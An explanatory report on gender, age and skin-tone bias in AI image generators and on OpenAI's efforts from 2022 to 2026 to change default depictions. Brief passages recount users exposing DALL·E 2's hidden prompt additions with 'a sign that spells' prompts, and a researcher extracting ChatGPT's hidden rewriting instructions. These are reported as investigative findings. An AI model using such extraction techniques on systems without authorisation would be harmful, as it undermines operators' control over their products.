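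A smaller share of librarians than curators were shown as men, although the share varied by type of library. If the 680 images in the gender table include all 230 curators from the earlier set, the other 450 show librarians, about 40% of them women. Spennemann and Kay Oddone's *What Do Librarians Look Like?* (abstract in a library news post by Price, 2025, *Journal Article*) examined images of school, public and academic librarians. ChatGPT's pictures overstated the share of men in all three settings, and only 6% of the academic librarians pictured were women. Most librarians looked white, and those in public and academic libraries tended to look older. The university setting may have made the system more likely to show men, but the abstract does not separate ChatGPT's choices from DALL·E's.

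### When the picture departs from the prompt

DALL·E usually followed a stated gender but was less reliable with other attributes. In the follow-up study, Spennemann measured prompt fidelity, which is how far an image shows what was explicitly specified in ChatGPT's prompt for DALL·E, rather than in the user's original request. The prompts for the 230 pictures of curators and 200 pictures of women specified 710 attributes in total, and DALL·E rendered 111 of them (15.6%) wrongly.

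| Attribute | Times specified | Rendered wrongly | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 74 | 28 | 38% |
| Clothing | 208 | 50 | 24% |
| Hair | 34 | 7 | 21% |
| Name tag | 64 | 7 | 11% |
| Clipboard or tablet | 158 | 12 | 8% |
| Glasses | 172 | 7 | 4% |

The overall error rate depends on which attributes ChatGPT mentioned. Prompts that mentioned age more often and clipboards less often would have produced more errors. Spennemann also scored DALL·E leniently on vague descriptions of hair and on extra clothing in the pictures of women, so stricter scoring would raise the rate.

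Age had the highest error rate, but it is also the hardest attribute to score. ChatGPT's prompts described 58 curators as middle-aged. In the images, three looked 10 to 20 years old, 16 looked 20 to 30, 30 looked 30 to 40, and only nine looked 40 to 50. If middle age means 40 to 50, DALL·E missed it in 49 of 58 cases, or 84%. If people in their thirties also count, it missed in 19 cases, or 33%. The study lists 30 correct and 20 incorrect renderings, which leaves eight unaccounted for.

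ChatGPT-4o, which had written the prompts, also estimated the curators' ages, and its estimates look too low. Of the 172 curators whose prompts gave no age, it judged 98 to be between 10 and 20, which is implausible for museum professionals, many of them bearded and wearing jackets. If ChatGPT underestimated every age by ten years, the number of the 58 "middle-aged" curators who looked 40 to 50 would rise from nine to 30.

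In the earlier study, Spennemann scored the images by eye and found a smaller problem. About 68% of the curators and librarians specified as middle-aged looked that age. DALL·E made 17% look young and 16% look old.

ChatGPT's estimates can still show whether the instruction had any effect, provided its errors were similar for both groups. ChatGPT estimated that 39 of the 58 "middle-aged" curators were 30 or older, compared with two of the 172 whose prompts gave no age. The word "middle-aged" therefore had a strong effect on DALL·E's images, though many of the people still looked younger than middle-aged.

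### Whether extra words correct the default

Adding words to a prompt corrects a default only if the image model follows them. For gender, DALL·E usually did. Suppose ChatGPT had asked for a woman in half of its prompts and a man in the other half. At the error rates in the gender table, about 49% of the pictures would have shown women:

0.5 × (37 ÷ 40) + 0.5 × (2 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.49

The same approach would work less well for age, because the pictures would match the specified age less often. An auditor who read only the rewritten prompts would then overestimate how much the default had changed.

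Other tests also found that rewriting can help, depending on who writes the prompt and which model receives it. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) covers 14 prompts about jobs, with four pictures per prompt from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The original wording produced only one gender for 12 of the jobs. After rewriting, the under-represented gender was still missing for seven jobs with Llama, two with Mistral, one with ChatGPT and none with Claude. The better rewrites described a person's visible features, while weaker ones often only added the word "diverse".

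*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, found equally wide variation in how image models respond to prompts designed to reduce stereotypes. The prompts made the output of Google's Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo much more diverse, but had a limited effect on DALL·E 3. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform group with another.

Correcting one attribute can also leave another unchanged or make it more uniform. Park and colleagues found that adding one demographic attribute to a prompt tended to increase skew in the attributes left unspecified. "A female civil engineer", for example, often produced white women with blonde hair. The 200 women in Spennemann's images fit this pattern, since the request specified their gender and all of them looked white. Spennemann recommends that users specify gender, age and ethnicity together. That gives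 users more control over a single picture but does not change what the system shows people who leave those details out.

### Evidence after DALL·E 3

All the pictures in Spennemann's comparisons of prompt and image were made before OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT in late March 2025, so the error rates apply to the older system. A limited search found no study that repeated the full comparison with a later ChatGPT image model.

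The museum study accidentally repeated part of its own test. Spennemann and Robinson made 230 of their pictures in early March 2025 and the other 120, all for maritime, science and technology museums, that September. They attribute every image to DALL·E, but the September pictures probably came from its replacement. None of those 120 pictures showed a woman (95% Wilson interval 0% to about 3%), and all the curators looked white. The 30 earlier pictures for the same kinds of museum had no women either, so the male default seems to have persisted after the model changed, at least for these curators. The researchers archived the September prompts but did not compare them with the pictures, so the source of the default is unknown.

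The earlier figures also make it less likely that the change of model explains why maritime and technology curators looked older than the others. In *Draw me a curator*, the first version of the study, Spennemann (2025) reported that 79% of the 230 curators looked young. Combined with the results by museum type, this implies that roughly 10 to 13 of the 30 March pictures for maritime, science and technology museums showed young curators. The share in September was similar, at about a third.

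Later evidence on librarians shows the opposite gender pattern. Ito and Grimes (2026), in *Occupational identities in the age of generative AI*, collected 94 images from ChatGPT 4 and 5, Midjourney 7 and two versions of Adobe Firefly, using prompts in English and Brazilian Portuguese. Women appeared in 69% of the images and outnumbered men in the output of all three companies' systems. About 63% of the librarians looked white. ChatGPT mostly showed people aged 40 to 60, whereas Firefly tended to show younger adults.

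These results do not establish that newer systems have reversed the male default. Only 22 of the images came from ChatGPT, and those came from a mixture of versions. The basic request was for "an image of a librarian", without specifying a typical librarian or a kind of library. Ito and Grimes did not compare rewritten prompts with the finished pictures. The difference could come from the wording, the language model, the image model or a combination.

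## Competence, pose, age and skin tone in images of authority

A generator could show equal numbers of men and women as chief executives and still give the men more visual signs of authority, for example by making them look older and more serious while the women look young and smile. Researchers have looked for such differences in pose, expression, age and skin tone, and have tested how words such as "competent" or "high income" change the person in the picture. Few of them prompted generators for images of executives, so much of this evidence bears on authority only indirectly.

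### The effect of the word "competent"

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel generated 1,344 portraits with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL for *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (2026). They registered their hypotheses in advance and collected the portraits in two rounds, about four weeks apart, in March and April 2025. The second round made it less likely that a brief change in one system explained the results.

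The study builds on the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that people judge others mainly on warmth and competence. Women are stereotyped as warmer and men as more competent. To test whether image generators reproduce these stereotypes, the researchers asked for a "color portrait photograph" of "a person", "a warm person" or "a competent person". Each system produced 64 pictures per prompt. One researcher labelled the gender of all 576 people, and a second labelled a fifth of them and agreed every time. The table shows the percentage of women.

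| System | Person | Warm person | Competent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48.4 | 45.3 | 28.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5 | 81.3 | 0 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 42.2 |
| All three | 73.4 | 71.4 | 23.4 |

Contrary to two of the hypotheses, men did not outnumber women when the prompt said only "person", and "warm" did not raise the share of women. As expected, "competent" raised the share of men in all three systems, from 27% to 77% overall. Weinmann and colleagues describe a man as 9.03 times more likely with "competent" in the prompt, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the probability roughly tripled.

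Adding the word "competent" to the prompt halved the share of women in Midjourney's images, to 42%. Because that share is not reliably different from 50%, an audit of the "competent" prompt alone would have passed it on parity and missed the effect.

The high share of women for "person" may depend on the wording. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that generators might associate colour portraits with women. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight downloadable models for "a photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", and the share of women ranged from 3% to 95%. It was only 17% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a later relative of the XL model. The drop caused by adding "competent" is stronger evidence than any of these baselines, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The result for "warm" is harder to interpret, since the word could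 also mean warmly dressed.

### Face size, smiles and head tilt

Weinmann and colleagues used another 768 portraits, half of "a man" and half of "a woman", to compare how the systems posed each gender. They measured three features that earlier research on photographs and paintings had linked to status:

- **Facial prominence** is how much of a picture the face takes up. Earlier studies usually divided the height of the face by the height of the visible person, and found that viewers tend to judge people with more prominent faces as more competent. Weinmann and colleagues divided the area of the face by the area of the picture. In a check of 30 pictures, the two methods had a correlation of 0.87.
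- **Smile intensity** is how far the mouth curves. The researchers drew a triangle between the corners of the mouth and the midpoint of the lips, then averaged the angles at the two corners. Viewers tend to see people who do not smile as more dominant.
- **Head tilt** is how many degrees the head leans to one side, which researchers have associated with low dominance.

| Measure | Women | Men | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 |
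|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face as a share of the picture | 10% | 13% | larger for men | no difference found | larger for men |
| Smile intensity | 16.6° | 14.0° | stronger for women | stronger for women | too few smiles |
| Head tilt | 7.7° | 5.6° | greater for women | slightly greater for women | no difference found |

The averages for women and men cover all three systems, except the smile averages, which cover only DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. DALL·E had the largest gender differences in facial prominence and head tilt. Stable Diffusion framed nearly everyone as a close portrait, which limited differences in face size.

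The researchers had planned to count smiles, but the count proved useless because everyone smiled in DALL·E's portraits, 97% did in Stable Diffusion's and fewer than 1% did in Midjourney's. They measured smile intensity instead, so the smile result comes from an unplanned test. They did not ask anyone to judge the portraits. The portraits show that the poses differ, but the link between those poses and perceived status comes from other research.

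Portraits of "a man" may also differ from pictures of men at work. *The Digital Mirror*, the Finnish comparison of DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, covers expressions in 602 occupational pictures from 2024. In DALL·E's pictures, 67% of women smiled but only 28% of men, whereas every man smiled in the portraits of "a man" a year later. Ideogram's figures were 75% and 33%. Women might smile more because generators place them in caring or service jobs, where smiling is part of the work. This seems to explain only some of the difference, because in jobs held mostly by women the gap was still 32 percentage points in both systems, compared with about 40 across all jobs.

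Naming an expression in the prompt can also change the proportion of men and women in the images. When Wei and colleagues added "sad", "angry", "disgusted" or "fearful" to their prompt, the share of men increased.

### Age, gender and rank

Generators tend to show young adults when a prompt gives no age. In Wei and colleagues' test with no emotion specified, people who looked under 40 made up 79% to 100% of the faces, depending on the model, compared with 63% of the world's population. The researchers also sorted the faces into 24 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Of the eight rarest, seven were of people aged 60 or over and five were of women.

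In *Designed to exclude?*, De Ninno, Melis and Belotti looked for visual ageism, leaving older people out of images or portraying them in a prejudiced way. They asked ChatGPT-4o, which was then using DALL·E 3, in Italian to illustrate 36 everyday activities. They made each request in three kinds of conversation, which produced 108 pictures containing 156 people. They classed 140 of these people, or 90%, as young. Even most of the "older" men looked to be in their forties or fifties.

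No picture showed an older woman alone. De Ninno and colleagues see this as double discrimination, by age and gender, but the numbers are too small to establish that. Only six pictures showed a woman alone. Of the 73 men shown alone, six looked older. At that rate, a group of six women would include an older one only about 40% of the time, so the absence of older women could result from how few women appeared.

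The choice of activities may also have made the people look younger. Every prompt involved technology, from a radio to a cryptocurrency investment, partly because the researchers wanted to elicit stereotypes. When they asked ChatGPT to explain its pictures, it described a man who looked to be in his thirties as 58, so its explanations are weak evidence of why it generated people of a particular age.

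Pictures of people in specific occupations provide better evidence that age and gender interact. *The Digital Mirror* found wrinkles, grey hair or a grey beard in 45% of Ideogram's men and 19% of its women. For DALL·E, the figures were 22% of men and 3% of women (one of 39). Only four of the 192 women across both systems had greying hair. Men and women often appeared in different jobs, so some of the age gap may reflect the occupation.

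The same researchers also compared professors with students in 11 subjects. In each system, more than three-quarters of the professors had grey hair, but almost none of the students did. Men made up 70% of Ideogram's professors but 45% of its students. DALL·E showed 42 men and one woman in each group, so comparing gender alone would not reveal the visible signs of seniority it gave the professors.

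For *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026) generated 4,400 pictures in July and August 2025 with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6, Leonardo AI and Google's Gemini. The pictures covered ten roles in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care, from trainees to heads of department. Two anaesthesiologists labelled everyone in the pictures and agreed more than 95% of the time. People who looked over 60 made up less than 3% of the total and appeared mainly in leadership roles, while trainees and junior staff tended to look youngest.

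In Beldagli and colleagues' figures, averaged across the four systems, men made up 75% of the department heads in single-person pictures and 77% of the "fellows", who are doctors in specialist training. This contradicts the paper's statement that heads had the highest share of men. The word "fellow" may itself suggest a man. Heads were more often male than the average for the other roles, which was 65%, but the share of men did not rise steadily with rank. Age seems to have distinguished leaders from trainees more clearly than gender did.

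### Why AlgorithmWatch did not count its politicians

*Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, by Kayser-Bril, provides a further comparison of how generators portray men and women, using politicians. It describes a test by AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated systems. In March and April 2024, AlgorithmWatch generated 8,700 pictures of German candidates for that year's European Parliament election. It used DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6 and Stable Diffusion XL, with four prompts in English and German such as "X gives a speech to a crowd", where X was a candidate's name.

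The prompts did not mention gender, but most first names suggest one, so the test is better evidence of how the systems depict male and female politicians than of how many of each they show. The women consistently looked young, white and thin, while the men often looked to be in their fifties, with a large chin and a beard. Of the three systems, DALL·E seemed to produce the most stereotypical pictures. Some of the details may have come from prompt rewriting, which turned one candidate's name into "a blonde female politician".

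AlgorithmWatch chose not to give percentages for these observations. Kayser-Bril argues that age and gender are hard to assess from a picture, and race harder still, and that an automated tool would have made this problem worse. AlgorithmWatch instead published the pictures for people to browse. This avoided false precision but left the size of the age gap unknown, and the published description does not show whether the gap was equally large in all three systems.

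Other studies suggest that researchers could have counted broad age groups. Beldagli and colleagues counted them with two human raters. Wei and colleagues used FairFace, a program that estimates age, gender and ethnicity from faces. In one set of photographs of adults, it put 86% of people in the right age group, and most of its errors placed people in a neighbouring group. FairFace is too imprecise to tell a politician of 38 from one of 42, but it is probably accurate enough to detect a gap between young women and men in their fifties.

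Age-estimation software is harder to check on generated faces. Wei and colleagues asked the generators for "young", "middle-aged" and "old" people and treated those words as the correct answers. This assumes that each generator depicted the requested age, which DALL·E often failed to do for museum curators.

### Income, rank and skin tone

Image generators also tend to show people in senior roles with lighter skin. Beldagli and colleagues rated 71% of the people in their hospital pictures as light-skinned and only 3% as dark-skinned, and light skin was most common among senior staff and leaders. Because the study compares different job titles, it cannot show which part of a title such as "head of department" led to the difference.

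*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) isolated one sign of social status, family income, by changing a single word in the prompt. Each prompt asked for a portrait, in the style of a government identity card, of someone in a particular occupation "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". The study covered 210 occupations and three commercial generators: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image-mini and xAI's Grok-2 Image. A stricter version of each prompt also required a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. Together, the prompts produced 2,520 portraits, of which 2,515 were usable.

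The researchers measured skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). All three generators depicted people from low-income families with darker skin. The last column below shows the difference between the two groups' average skin tones, divided by the typical spread within each group. By a common convention, 0.8 or more counts as a large effect.

| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Difference | Standardised effect |
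|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Image-mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Grok-2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

When the prompt included "high income", 96% of all portraits fell in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69% when it included "low income". The change was greatest for GPT-5 Image-mini, from 98% to 60%. The stricter prompts slightly reduced the effect of income in every generator, but the reductions were small enough to be due to chance.

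Every prompt in the study mentioned income, so the study cannot show whether "high income" made people lighter than the default, "low income" made them darker, or both. It also did not compare the portraits with real data on income and skin tone, so its claim that the generators "amplify" stereotypes goes beyond its evidence. The prompts also describe a person's family background rather than their own position. An executive could come from a low-income family, and the results suggest that mentioning this would tend to make the executive's skin darker in the image.

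A language model, GPT-5 mini, assigned all the skin-tone labels. Maurya and colleagues chose it after testing three models on 1,515 photographs of 19 real people whose position on the Monk scale was already known. GPT-5 mini was off by an average of 0.93 steps, compared with 1.46 for 60 volunteers who each rated 108 images. When the scale was divided into light, medium and dark, the model chose the right group 81% of the time and the volunteers 59%.

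This shows that the model can label real photographs at least as well as untrained people, but nobody checked its labels on the generated portraits. An average error of 0.93 is larger than the income effect for Grok, though random errors should mostly cancel out over hundreds of pictures, unlike a consistent error. If smart clothes led the model to label skin as lighter, for example, the labels would exaggerate the effect of income. The strict prompts removed differences in background but not in clothing. Even so, a labelling error would have to be large to account for the 38-point change in GPT-5 Image-mini's portraits.

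### Composite portraits for the public

Ding and colleagues designed GLEaN, the method behind their composite faces from Stable Diffusion XL, for people who don't work with statistics and may get little from tables like these. Each composite blends more than 1,000 pictures from a prompt such as "a business executive". Software first discards faces that are turned or tilted too far, then lines up the eyes in the rest. The researchers used the median colour at each point instead of the average because a few unusual pictures affect the median less, which makes the composite sharper.

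The composites for "a business executive", "a leader" and "a politician" each showed a man's face. Ding and colleagues used software to match each composite's skin to the Monk scale, and all three came out at 6. Composites of people such as "a felon" and "a prisoner" came out at 8 or 9. The link between status and lighter skin had exceptions, such as "an elite", which produced a woman with a skin tone of 7. These values can be compared with each other but not with those for the portraits in the income study, because Ding and colleagues matched the colour of the pixels directly, whereas GPT-5 mini judged the whole picture.

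Ding and colleagues surveyed 291 adults in the United States to test whether composites help people notice bias. They randomly assigned 150 people to see all 40 composites and 141 to see a table with the gender split and average skin tone for each prompt. Participants then rated how far the system favoured men or women, and lighter or darker skin, in broad groups such as white-collar and criminal roles, without being able to look back at the pictures or the table.

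The people who saw composites and those who saw the table both recognised the main patterns, including lighter skin in white-collar roles. The composite group spent an average of 56 seconds looking, compared with 83 seconds for the table group, and the two groups reported similar confidence and understanding. On a five-point scale, agreement that AI systems treat all groups equally fell by 0.64 points after the composites and 0.85 after the table. Trust in AI outputs fell by 0.42 after the composites and 0.60 after the table. The differences between the two formats were not statistically significant, but a survey of this size could have missed a modest advantage for either one.

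The composites therefore saved time without clearly making the bias easier to understand. Participants rated the table as slightly clearer, although this difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance either. Republicans were more concerned about the patterns after seeing composites (3.90 out of 5) than after seeing the table (3.02). This might mean that faces concern some people more than numbers do, but it was one of only two significant results among 114 tests of differences between demographic or political groups, and chance alone would produce about one at that threshold.

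Composites may also make a bias look stronger than it is, because they hide the size of a majority. Participants who saw the composites reported a male skew in "vulnerable" roles such as refugees and homeless people, but those who saw the table of actual percentages did not report a significant one. Ding and colleagues also warn that composites shared without explanation could reinforce the stereotypes they are meant to expose.

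## OpenAI's changes to default depictions, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 OpenAI has tried several ways of changing whom its generators show by default. It has adjusted training data, added hidden words to users' prompts and let a language model rewrite prompts openly. In 2025 it announced plans to add more varied examples late in training. By OpenAI's own measurements, the system it released in March 2025 showed more varied people than DALL·E 3 did, though most of them were men.

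### Filtered training pictures and "a ceo"

The first of these changes corrected a gender bias that OpenAI's own data filtering had increased. Before training DALL·E 2, the company used software to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. To check the filter, it trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on unfiltered pictures and one on filtered pictures. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports that the unfiltered model showed more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", while the filtered model showed almost exclusively men.

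OpenAI suggested two causes. Pictures on the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The filter may also have been biased in how it classified pictures as sexual. OpenAI had deliberately made it overcautious, so it removed about 5% of the collection, and most of those pictures didn't break any rules.

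The company then found that filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5% (0.86 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.915). If the drop were uniform, a 30% share of women would become about 28%, much too small a change to make chief executives almost exclusively male. The filter may have removed pictures of businesswomen at a higher rate than other pictures of women, or the model may have magnified a small difference. OpenAI gave no counts for "a ceo", so chance could also have contributed.

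To correct the imbalance without restoring the removed pictures, OpenAI made some of the remaining ones count for more during training. It trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, then gave each picture a weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier put the probability of "unfiltered" at 80%, the weight was 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. A high weight meant that the filter had removed many similar pictures, so the remaining ones counted more in training. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" came within 1% of their original levels. The retrained model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples that OpenAI had found.

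This method could only undo the filter's effect. The unfiltered model already depicted more men than women as chief executives, and OpenAI left that skew for later work. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for the most serious material. According to OpenAI, this enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

### Hidden words in DALL·E 2

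On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". The announcement did not explain how the technique worked.

Users began to work it out the same day. *A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) recounts how the Twitter user Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". OpenAI's system had apparently added these words to the end of the prompt, so they became the text on the sign.

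Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). The prompt "A person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A request for a stick figure in front of a sign produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE".

Legible words were strong evidence that the system had altered a prompt because, as the researcher Jamie Simon told New Scientist, generators of that period rarely produced coherent text that was not in the prompt. A blank or garbled sign would have proved little, since the system altered only some prompts and could have added its words elsewhere in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the system added a race and gender to under-specified prompts "with weights based on the world's population".

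With those weights, about half of DALL·E 2's chief executives would have been women if the model had followed the added words every time, compared with 31% of chief executives in the United States workforce. But the 2023 audit by Luccioni and colleagues found no women among DALL·E 2's chief executives, although OpenAI had named "CEO" as a prompt that the technique covered. The researchers may have collected their images before the change, or through a version of the service that did not include it.

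The only evidence of success that OpenAI published was a ratio from an internal evaluation, in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not publish the underlying percentages, the number of users or the prompts, so the ratio could reflect a rise from 1% to 12% of users or from 8% to 96%.

Even with those details, the rating would not measure the default depiction of any particular role. A user could truthfully call a set of nine men and one woman more diverse than a set of ten men. The rating also does not show whether users got the picture they wanted. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in July 2022 a user of OpenAI's developer forum complained that a character's ethnicity kept changing between the pictures of a storyboard.

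Critics objected to both the secrecy and the method. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that the change was "a sticking plaster" that left the social causes of the bias in place. Offert and Phan argue that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". They are right that OpenAI changed the prompts and not the model, since the old default would return if OpenAI stopped adding the words. But people who see only the finished pictures have more reason to care whether the added words worked, and OpenAI published too little to establish that.

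### Open rewriting in DALL·E 3

In October 2023, OpenAI made prompt rewriting an acknowledged part of the product with DALL·E 3. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, rewrote the prompts. During an early trial, OpenAI had analysed more than 100,000 requests and found that the people in the pictures tended to look white, young and female, so it changed ChatGPT's instructions so that the rewritten prompts would describe more varied people.

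The word "female" is surprising because OpenAI later found that DALL·E 3's pictures of individuals were 86% male. But trial users wrote their own prompts, and some presumably asked for women, whereas the later test used under-specified prompts such as "a doctor". A generator can therefore show mostly women in everyday use but mostly men when someone asks for a professional.

OpenAI compared six ways of rewriting prompts. It tried ChatGPT's instructions with and without the changes, and also tried adding a second language model to rewrite the prompt again. The scores combine several tasks and are meaningful only relative to one another.

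| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Changed | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with the changed instructions and no second rewrite, citing speed, performance and user experience. That version scored 3.2 points above the original and 13.1 points below the best alternative. In its demographic tests, OpenAI checked whether the rewritten text added gender and race where it should and in what proportions, but did not count the people in the finished pictures.

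ChatGPT displayed the rewritten prompt, so users no longer needed the sign test. In December 2023, Offert and Phan asked for a lawyer holding a blank sign. The text that ChatGPT sent to DALL·E described a "young East Asian male lawyer".

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and add people where none belonged. In one of its examples, rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings. In another, adding "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man in a park changed the background as well as the man.

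In December 2023 the researcher Derek Leben extracted a version of the rewriting instructions that required GPT-4 to specify each person's gender and ancestry and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". According to Popular AI, Leben and Vincent Conitzer reported that this rule was gone a month later. Instructions extracted from a chatbot may be incomplete, but the rule's removal would help explain why ChatGPT mentioned ethnicity in none of the 680 prompts for curators and librarians that Spennemann later saved.

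Equal probability also differed from the policy OpenAI had described in 2022, which would weight groups by their share of the world's population. Under equal probability, small groups on the list appear as often as large ones.

### A politician's name becomes a description

OpenAI's API continued to add demographic details to DALL·E 3 prompts after that rule had reportedly disappeared from ChatGPT. In a test AlgorithmWatch ran in March and April 2024, a German prompt described Hannah Neumann, a candidate for the European Parliament, giving a speech in front of a crowd. According to Kayser-Bril, the system's English version replaced her with "a blonde female politician".

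The language model removed the politician's name from this prompt and added a gender and a hair colour. DALL·E received a request for a blonde woman, although the user had named a particular politician without describing her. OpenAI removed the names of public figures to avoid producing their likenesses. In one of its own examples, "Kim Jong-un" became "A political leader".

Another prompt placed the politician Martin Häusling at dinner with staff. The rewritten version described him as "a middle-aged Caucasian male" and the staff as two women, one Black and one Middle Eastern, and two men, one Hispanic and one South Asian. The description of Häusling may simply have been accurate, so this example does not establish a pattern. But it shows how a system could produce a varied group with a white man in charge, and an audit that counted everyone in the picture together would miss that.

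Kayser-Bril could read these rewritten prompts through the programming interface but reports that the regular interface hid them. That conflicts with what Offert and Phan saw in ChatGPT a few months earlier. OpenAI may have changed the display, or the two accounts may describe different products.

Some users objected to the additions even when they could read them. In January 2024 a developer asked for a picture of a child named Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt gave the children five ethnicities, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could be left unspecified.

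Popular AI, which describes that complaint, also cites an experiment in which 1,891 people wrote prompts to reproduce target pictures. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic prompt rewriting cut its advantage by 58%. That figure covers rewriting in general, not the specific effect of demographic additions. The copying task also rewarded precision, and rewriting may help people who have only a rough idea of what they want.

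### The evaluation of March 2025

OpenAI compared GPT-4o's built-in image generator with DALL·E 3 when it released the new system on 25 March 2025. It used under-specified prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person", and for groups, such as "three construction workers". It ran prompts 20 times to see how often the results varied. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | DALL·E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
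|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who looked male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| People who looked white | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| People with light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Prompts that yielded both genders | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompts that yielded more than one ethnicity | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Ethnicity entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

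The images became more varied on every measure, but ethnicity changed much more than gender. Among individuals, the white share fell by 23 percentage points and the male share by 7. Most of the ethnic change was a rise in the share of people who looked Black, from 0% to 19%.

By contrast, the combined share of people who looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian fell from 7% to 4%. More than half of the world's population lives in Asia, so the new system was further from the 2022 standard in this respect. OpenAI no longer used that standard. It wrote that its eventual goal was to adapt the people in under-specified pictures to each user's location.

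The entropy figures reveal more about gender than the overall percentages do. If all the pictures of individuals formed one pool, a split of 79% men and 21% women would give:

−(0.79 × log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 × log₂ 0.21) ≈ 0.74

OpenAI reported an entropy of 0.27, probably because it averaged the entropy of separate prompts, as it probably also did for DALL·E 3's figure of 0.17. OpenAI's description of its method suggests this calculation. The results are also consistent with it, since all 12 entropy figures OpenAI published for gender, ethnicity and skin tone are lower than the pooled percentages would give.

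If 0.27 is an average over prompts, it can be used to estimate the gender split in the mixed results. Both genders appeared for 46% of the prompts. The other 54% produced only one gender in 20 runs, so each had an entropy of 0. The mixed prompts must then have averaged 0.27 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.59, which corresponds to a split of about 86 to 14, or roughly 17 people of one gender and three of the other in 20 pictures. For DALL·E 3, the same calculation gives about 18 and two.

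Most prompts therefore returned only one gender, and the rest typically returned a large majority of one. The share of women in a given role thus often differed from the overall figure of 21%. If every mixed prompt had favoured men by 86 to 14, about 15% of all prompts would have produced only women and 39% only men. The actual split probably differs from this estimate, since some mixed prompts may have favoured women.

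OpenAI did not publish results for individual prompts, so its figures do not show which group "a CEO" belonged to. One clue comes from Contreras's audit of GPT Image 1, the version of the same system for developers, which found men in at least 96% of the pictures of stereotypically male professions.

The near-balance in groups is easier to achieve, because a single picture of three people can include both men and women, and 20 such pictures show 60 people, any of whom could be an exception. The near-balance is also weak evidence of who leads the group, as the example of Häusling's dinner shows.

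The evaluation has other gaps. OpenAI did not give the number of prompts or the error rate of its automated labels, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. DALL·E 3's gender percentages for groups add up to only 96%, although OpenAI noted that it had adjusted all figures to total 100%. These gaps are too small to explain the fall in the white share, but they leave more doubt about the 7-point change in gender.

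OpenAI did not explain what caused the improvement. It said it planned to invest in better methods for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from its main collection of data, including the use of more varied examples. Training on these examples would change the model itself, unlike adding hidden words to a prompt.

### Variety where the prompt leaves no room for it

A generator can also vary people's demographics when it should not, as Google's Gemini did in 2024. OpenAI therefore ran a second test, using prompts that it thought should produce the same demographic attributes every time, such as "the founding fathers" and "a stereotypical Indian person". DALL·E 3's pictures matched the expected attributes 92% of the time, and GPT-4o's did so 97% of the time.

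The newer system varied people more when the prompt allowed it and made fewer mistakes when the prompt didn't, so at least on these tests, OpenAI did not have to trade accuracy for variety.

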